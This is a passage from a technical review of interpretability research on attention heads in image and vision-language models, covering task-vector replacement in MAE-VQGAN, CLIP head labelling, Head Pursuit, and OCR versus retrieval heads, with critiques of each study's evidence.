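### Replacing an example with head outputs

There is much better evidence that heads in image models can carry a task. In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied MAE-VQGAN, a ViT that fills in missing parts of images by choosing from a codebook. Its prompt is a single picture divided into quarters. The top row shows an example input and its output, such as a photograph and a mask of its main object. The bottom row has a new photograph and a blank quarter for the model to complete.

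They first recorded each head's average output at each token position over many prompts for the same task. To see which outputs reflect the task, they divided the variance across all tasks by the average variance within one task. The top head scored 2.17, and its outputs formed clear clusters by task. The lowest-scoring heads in their comparison scored about 0.02. They acknowledge that this ratio can also pick up superficial differences, such as masks being black and white while photographs are in colour.

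They then removed the example from the prompt and replaced some of the head outputs with the task's averages. The model has 512 heads, which already allows 2⁵¹² possible selections, so they searched with REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. Every candidate replacement starts with a probability of about 0.27. At each step, the search draws 32 random selections for each of ten images, runs the model on all 320, and compares the results with the correct outputs. It then adjusts the probabilities along the gradient

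∇L = E[L(y, F(x | z)) ∇ log p(z)]

where z is a selection, p(z) its probability, F(x | z) the model's output for image x with those replacements, and L the error compared with the correct output y. Selections that lead to large errors become less likely. The search ran for 600 steps.

The table shows results averaged over four sets of images. The segmentation column measures overlap with the correct mask, so higher is better. The other columns show errors, so lower is better.

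| Method | Segmentation | Brightening | Colouring | Filling a hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with one example | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| Replacements chosen for each task | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |
| One set of locations for all tasks | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.558 |
| Replacements at random locations | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |

With replacements chosen for each task, the model did better without an example than it originally did with one. The comparison is uneven, because the search used ten images with correct answers and the averages drew on many more prompts. But the segmentation result is hard to explain as a change in the output's general appearance. The same averages are used for every new image, so they can't contain the location of its object. The model still has to find the object, and the replacements determine what it does with that object.

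Replacing a head's output only at selected tokens or quarters of the picture worked better than replacing it at every token, with segmentation scores of 0.34 to 0.35 compared with about 0.25. Most of the effect came from the decoder, the part that produces the missing quarter. Replacements in the decoder alone scored 0.31 on average, compared with about 0.13 for the encoder alone. Hojel and colleagues conclude that both parts are essential, but replacements in both together scored only 0.325 in this comparison. That score matches, on each image set, their results for the locations shared by all tasks. If they meant to use the task-specific score of 0.353, the encoder's contribution would be larger, though still small.

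### Are these function-vector heads?

Researchers identify function-vector heads in language models by a similar replacement. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* describes the procedure, which shuffles the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. It then replaces one head's output with that head's average from intact prompts and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer:

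S_FV = P(correct | shuffled examples, head replaced) − P(correct | shuffled examples)

In most of the 12 models studied, inserting the summed average outputs of the top 2 per cent of heads recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling. In the visual result, average head outputs can also replace working examples. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to models that take both images and text.

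Image and language models correspond less closely in where they store the task. In language models, a few heads at the last token of the prompt can each have a measurable effect. When Hojel and colleagues followed the language method and scored activations one at a time in MAE-VQGAN, the resulting replacements reached 0.230 on segmentation, well below the original model's 0.338. The language method did relatively better in Llama-2-7B, reaching 82.5 per cent accuracy at naming a country's capital without examples, compared with 95.1 per cent with ten examples. Hojel and colleagues' joint search reached 95.2 per cent. The same search works in both modalities, but the task seems to be spread across more locations in the image model, at least in this one case.

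Function-vector and induction heads overlap little in language models. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 per cent of heads of each type didn't overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. Function-vector heads affect few-shot accuracy more than induction heads do, but the difference depends on model size. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types had similar effects.

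Function-vector heads also appear later in training than induction heads, at around step 16,000 of 143,000 in the Pythia models, compared with step 1,000. Many begin as induction heads, so the researchers speculate that induction is a stepping stone to carrying a task, although some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. If the idea holds for images, a model such as MAE-VQGAN should develop heads that pass the repeated-block test before it can follow an example.

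MAE-VQGAN would suit this experiment because it fills in hidden patches, has a codebook, and can perform a task from an example. The matching test would have to use the decoder, since the encoder never processes the hidden patches. Hojel and colleagues showed that inserting head outputs is enough to set the task, but they didn't remove those outputs from ordinary prompts to test whether the model needs them. Removing those outputs, and separately removing any heads that pass the repeated-block test, would show which matter when the model learns from an example image. Removing equal numbers of random outputs from the same layers would be the control.

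## Can heads labelled by content, as in CLIP, be matched to heads labelled by operation?

Names such as "previous-token head" and "copying head" describe an operation, meaning where a head attends or how its output relates to the token it attended to. These operation labels apply whatever the input is about. Researchers who study CLIP and vision-language models (VLMs) have mostly named heads for a subject instead, such as colour, location or number. These content labels don't specify how a head finds or processes its subject.

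The same head could be both a colour head and a copying head if it attends to a patch and passes on the patch's colour. Content labels rarely show which operation a head performs, because most methods for assigning them examine only what the head writes or only where it attends.

### Splitting CLIP's image vector by head

CLIP's image and text encoders give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this shared space to describe heads in words. The CLS token's final vector is the sum of its starting vector and what each layer wrote into its residual stream. Leaving aside normalization, each head's contribution from one token is

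c = α P W z

where z is the token's vector, α is the attention that CLS pays to it, W is the head's OV matrix, and P projects the result into the shared space. Adding up c over all heads, layers and tokens gives the image vector, apart from the starting vector and what the MLPs contribute.

Suppose the shared space has two dimensions, with the text "red" at (1, 0) and "beach" at (0, 1), and the model has two heads and two patches.

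| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Total for the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Head B | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 4) |
| Total for the patch | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | (3, 5) |

The image vector, (3, 5), has a dot product of 3 with "red", all from head A, and 5 with "beach", 4 of which come from head B. Adding by column instead shows that 4 of the 5 points for "beach" come from patch 2, which is probably where the beach is.

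In CLIP, replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also had little effect. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore labelled only the heads in the last four layers, of which ViT-Large has 64.

The sum includes only direct contributions, so it leaves out any effect a head has on the image vector through later heads. Most offset local heads are in a ViT's early layers, which this method does not cover. Content labels in CLIP and operation labels such as "offset local" mostly describe different heads because researchers looked for them at different depths.

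### From a head's output to a label

The labelling algorithm, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, it picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variance in the head's outputs across images. It then removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats.

For example, head A might write (3, 1), (0, 1) and (−3, 1) for three images, where the first coordinate is "red" and the second is "beach". The variance is 6 along "red" and zero along "beach", so TextSpan picks "red". A label therefore describes what varies in a head's output across images and omits anything the head writes for every image.

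Sixty descriptions per head retain most of the useful information. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto the directions of its 60 descriptions, and replaced everything else with averages. ViT-Large then classified 72.77 per cent of ImageNet correctly, compared with 75.25 per cent for the intact model.

A person then reads the top descriptions and chooses a name. For one head, the descriptions include an isosceles triangle, an oval and a sphere, which suggests "shapes". *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) uses ChatGPT for this step, with five hand-labelled heads as examples, to label heads in several CLIP models.

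Some of these names, such as "counting", sound like operations. The counting head's descriptions include images with four people and with six subjects, but also images of the numbers 3 and 10. The head may only pass on number information that earlier layers have worked out.

The labels also depend on the pool of descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had already noticed, such as colours, which makes those labels easier to find. Many heads still had no single subject. They suggest that some heads have no coherent property, that the pool may lack the right descriptions, or that some heads can be understood only in combination with others.

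### Removing the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues tested their location labels on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. Models tend to misclassify a waterbird shown on land. Replacing the direct contributions of all the location heads with averages raised ViT-Large's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 57.7 per cent in the best of five attempts. The gains were smaller in ViT-Base (45.6 to 57.5, against 52.3 for random heads) and ViT-Huge (37.2 to 43.3, against 37.0).

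So these heads carry background information that affects the classification, most clearly in ViT-Large, but how they get it is less certain. For one location head, the patches that contributed most to "Photo taken in Paris, France" showed the Eiffel Tower. The head may attend to landmarks, but a patch's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its transformed vector. A head that attends evenly to the whole picture could therefore produce the same map if the tower's patches had larger values in the text's direction.

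### Head Pursuit: one dictionary for text and images

A generative language model's unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so each row is a direction labelled with a token. The model scores a possible next token by the dot product of that token's row with the model's final vector. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses these rows to describe the outputs of attention heads. Its algorithm picks the row that best matches a head's outputs across many inputs, fits the outputs to the rows chosen so far, subtracts the fit, and repeats the search on what is left.

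In the language model Mistral-7B, Head Pursuit found one head whose top tokens were names of months and another whose top tokens were nationalities. The same procedure works on a VLM, because its language model processes image tokens with heads that write into the same residual stream. Head Pursuit is therefore the closest thing to a common method for labelling heads by content, but it can't label heads in a vision model such as DINO, which has neither an output vocabulary nor a text encoder.

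To find heads for a chosen subject, Basile and colleagues keep only the rows for relevant words and rank heads by how much of their output variance those rows explain. They then multiply the top heads' outputs by −1. The effects are probably larger than ablation would produce, because ablating an output h subtracts h, while reversing it subtracts 2h and pushes the model in the opposite direction. They also reversed the control heads, which were matched by layer, so the comparison is fair.

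In Mistral-7B, reversing eight heads selected for country names (0.8 per cent of all heads) noticeably lowered performance on trivia questions with a country as the answer. Performance on other questions fell more gradually, and reversing random heads had no significant effect. When heads were instead chosen by the average score they gave to country words, a simpler method, reversing them lowered performance equally on both kinds of question. A head can therefore score highly for a subject and matter just as much for other questions.

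A test on toxic language used a less complete word list. Reversing 32 heads reduced the number of toxic responses to 66 per cent of the original on one set of prompts and 49 per cent on another. Reversing random heads resulted in 113 and 95 per cent of the original number.

In the VLM LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the researchers selected heads by their average output over the image patches. Reversing 32 of them severely reduced accuracy on all six image classification datasets, while reversing random heads from the same layers did much less harm. Heads selected on handwritten digits overlapped substantially with those selected on photographed house numbers. Reversing either set also hurt the recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

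Reversing 16 heads removed almost all words for colours, sentiments or quantities from image captions, depending on which heads the researchers chose. The captions kept more than 80 per cent of their original quality score. For example, the caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost only the word "pink". Multiplying 32 heads by 5 raised the number of words in the target category by more than 60 per cent.

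These results are good evidence that content labels can identify heads that affect what a model writes about in both text and image tasks, but weaker evidence that the same heads serve both. A direct test would use one list of colour words to rank a VLM's heads on text and on images, do the same for the text model it came from, and compare the rankings. The method also averages each head's output over the tokens of the prompt or image before the search, which discards the positions needed to distinguish copying from, say, attending to the previous token.

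### Heads named for attending to the image

*Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* labels heads by their target instead. This study examined nine LLaVA-type models and looked for "visual heads", which attend to image tokens while the model answers a question. Each head's score is

score = w (1 + C f(l))

where w is its attention to the image, C is between 0 and 1 and rises as the attention becomes more concentrated, and f(l) is larger in early layers.

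Visual heads clustered mainly in the early and middle layers, whereas the study describes text retrieval heads as spread across the layers. The function f favours early layers by design, but maps of the raw attention weights showed similar clustering, so f isn't the only cause.

A larger problem is that image tokens dominate the input. In the main dataset they made up 576 of about 650 tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give 89 per cent of it to the image. In late layers, where f is small, such a head would outscore one that gave 60 per cent of its attention to a single informative patch. A head that attended mostly to a visual attention sink would also count as visual.

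Masking gives the label more support. On a test of whether objects are present in an image, masking the 20 highest-scoring heads in the early third of LLaVA-1.5-7B's layers lowered accuracy by 28.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the middle third and 7.2 for the late third. Masking 20 random heads lowered it by 1 to 4 points. The top heads are important for processing images, especially in the early layers, but this could be because they gather details, identify objects or pass information between patches.

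Not all heads that attend to images cluster in early layers, either. Among the image-retrieval heads that Li and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL-32B, those that ranked highly only with 8,000 tokens of context were in layer 33 on average, while those that ranked highly only with 128,000 tokens were in layer 52. Across six VLMs, only 60 per cent of the top image-retrieval heads stayed the same between those two lengths. The label "visual head" therefore describes what a head attends to, which many kinds of head may have in common.

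### Are text-reading heads retrieval heads?

Optical character recognition (OCR) heads copy printed words out of images. Their closest counterparts in language models are the retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues defined in 2024. When a language model repeats a fact hidden in a long text, a retrieval head attends most strongly to the token in the text that the model is copying.

In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) adapted this definition by turning such texts into pictures. A head scored when its strongest attention fell on an image patch containing part of the answer. Both definitions describe attending to the source of the next token, whether that source is text or an image.

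Baek and colleagues nevertheless concluded that OCR heads and retrieval heads are distinct. Their main evidence was the Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, which was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B. But this measure also falls when one set is larger than the other, and they found 91 per cent more OCR heads than retrieval heads on average. If that ratio held in both models, about three quarters of the retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-7B would also be OCR heads, as would about a third of those in InternVL2-8B.

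Masking the heads gives a more informative comparison. The table shows F1 scores on questions about document images (DocVQA) and about ordinary text (NQ).

| Model and test | Intact | 20 OCR heads masked | 20 retrieval heads masked | 20 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, images | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text | 58.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, images | 39.1 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
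| InternVL2-8B, text | 58.3 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.6 |

In Qwen2-VL-7B, the OCR heads matter mainly for images, while the retrieval heads matter for both images and text. In InternVL2-8B, the retrieval heads seem to have no special role in either test, though masking them lowered the score on another text benchmark from 35.8 to 25.7.

In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had smaller models transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas, and compared the top 20 heads for each task with the top 20 for text retrieval. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the text retrieval heads included 13 of the top 20 for passages, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas. The model has 336 heads, so about one would overlap by chance in each comparison. Removing the top 20 retrieval heads raised the error rate for transcribing text from 0.11 to 0.62, and removing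 the top 20 text transcription heads cut text retrieval recall from 0.91 to 0.36.

The effects were less symmetrical in Qwen3-VL-2B, where removing 27 heads chosen for text transcription lowered retrieval recall only from 1.00 to 0.97. The two papers differ in models, tasks and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that many heads copy from either source and some favour one of them.

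Huangfu and colleagues tested what the shared heads pass on by using pairs of images that differed in a single character. They kept a head's attention fixed and replaced its value vectors at that character with those from the other image. In the text task, this moved the model's preference towards the other character by 4.5 logits (the scores before the softmax), compared with 0.7 for random heads from the same layers. Swapping values elsewhere in the image had almost no effect. The heads therefore pass on the identity of the character they attend to, although the swap alone never changed the model's output.

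An OCR head can thus be labelled by both operation (copying from the source of the next token) and content (printed text). This is the best-supported match between the two kinds of label, because the evidence includes attention, output and ablation.

### Probing for cognitive functions

Labels can also name the kind of problem a head helps with. *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced CogVision, a dataset of 5,744 subquestions that GPT-4.1 produced by breaking up harder questions about images. Each subquestion has one of eight labels, such as low-level visual reception (colour, shape or position), mathematical reasoning and decision-making.

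For each head and function, a linear probe was trained on the head's output while the model answered, to distinguish answers that required that function from answers that required a different one. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes on fewer than 7 per cent of heads exceeded 0.9 accuracy across the eight functions.

This is hard to interpret as specialization for two reasons. Each probe also received the average output of all heads in the layer, so a head could score well partly because of information from other heads. And the probes may not have needed to detect reasoning. Answers to mathematical questions are often numbers, for instance, so a probe that recognized numbers could do well.

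The ablations are stronger evidence, though uneven. Jiang and colleagues suppressed the top 10 per cent of heads for each function. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, suppressing the selected heads reduced accuracy on the mathematical subquestions to zero, compared with 66 per cent when random heads were suppressed. Suppressing heads selected for an unrelated function also reduced accuracy less. But in the 7B model, at most about 2 per cent of heads exceeded 0.9 for any one function, so a set of 10 per cent probably includes many heads that are not specialised.

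On other benchmarks, the effects varied widely between models. Suppressing the mathematics heads cut Clevr-Math scores from 94 to 0 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 93 to 13 for InternVL3-8B, but only from 70 to 59 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. InternVL3-2B's score rose from 20 to 29. Suppressing the heads for high-level vision lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on OK-VQA from 54 to 7 but left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's at 55.

Probe accuracy shows what can be read from a head's output, but later layers may not use it. This is a particular risk with copying heads, because a head that passes on much of a patch's vector passes on its colour, texture and object class together. Probes for all three could succeed even if the model used only one. Jiang and colleagues found that 18 per cent of the selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B served more than one function. These heads may do several jobs or perform one general operation.

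### Giving a head both labels

A content label describes the subject matter a head handles, and an operation label describes how the head handles it, so a content label can neither confirm nor refute an operation label. For example, the rhyme-matching head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is an induction head by operation and a sound head by content. A VLM head that promotes the word "red" might copy it from an earlier caption, read it from a red patch, or infer it from the word "strawberry", and Head Pursuit could give the same label in all three cases.

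Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, tested separately where heads attend and what their outputs contain. They gave vision-language models (VLMs) several photographs and a question about an object in one of them, such as a zebra. At the word "zebra", "pointer" heads put most of their attention on the photograph with the zebra. A small trained network could identify that photograph from a "writer" head's output alone.

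On another benchmark, a single pointer head found the right image among ten 79 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 57 per cent for CLIP. Yet the top 100 pointers and top 100 writers shared only 35 to 47 heads, though this was well above chance (about nine in Qwen3-VL-8B). Ablating heads on both lists had the most consistent effects, while the effects of ablating heads on only one list were harder to distinguish from those of ablating random heads. A label based on attention or output alone may therefore pick out many heads that matter little to the answer.

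A CLIP colour head would need similar tests before anyone could match it to a copying head in a language model. Researchers could change the colour of one object, keep the head's attention fixed, and swap in only the new value vectors from that object's patches. If the head's output moved towards the new colour, and swapping values elsewhere had no effect, the head would be passing on the colour of what it attends to. If the output moved only when the swap covered patches across the image, the head would more likely be summarizing the whole scene.
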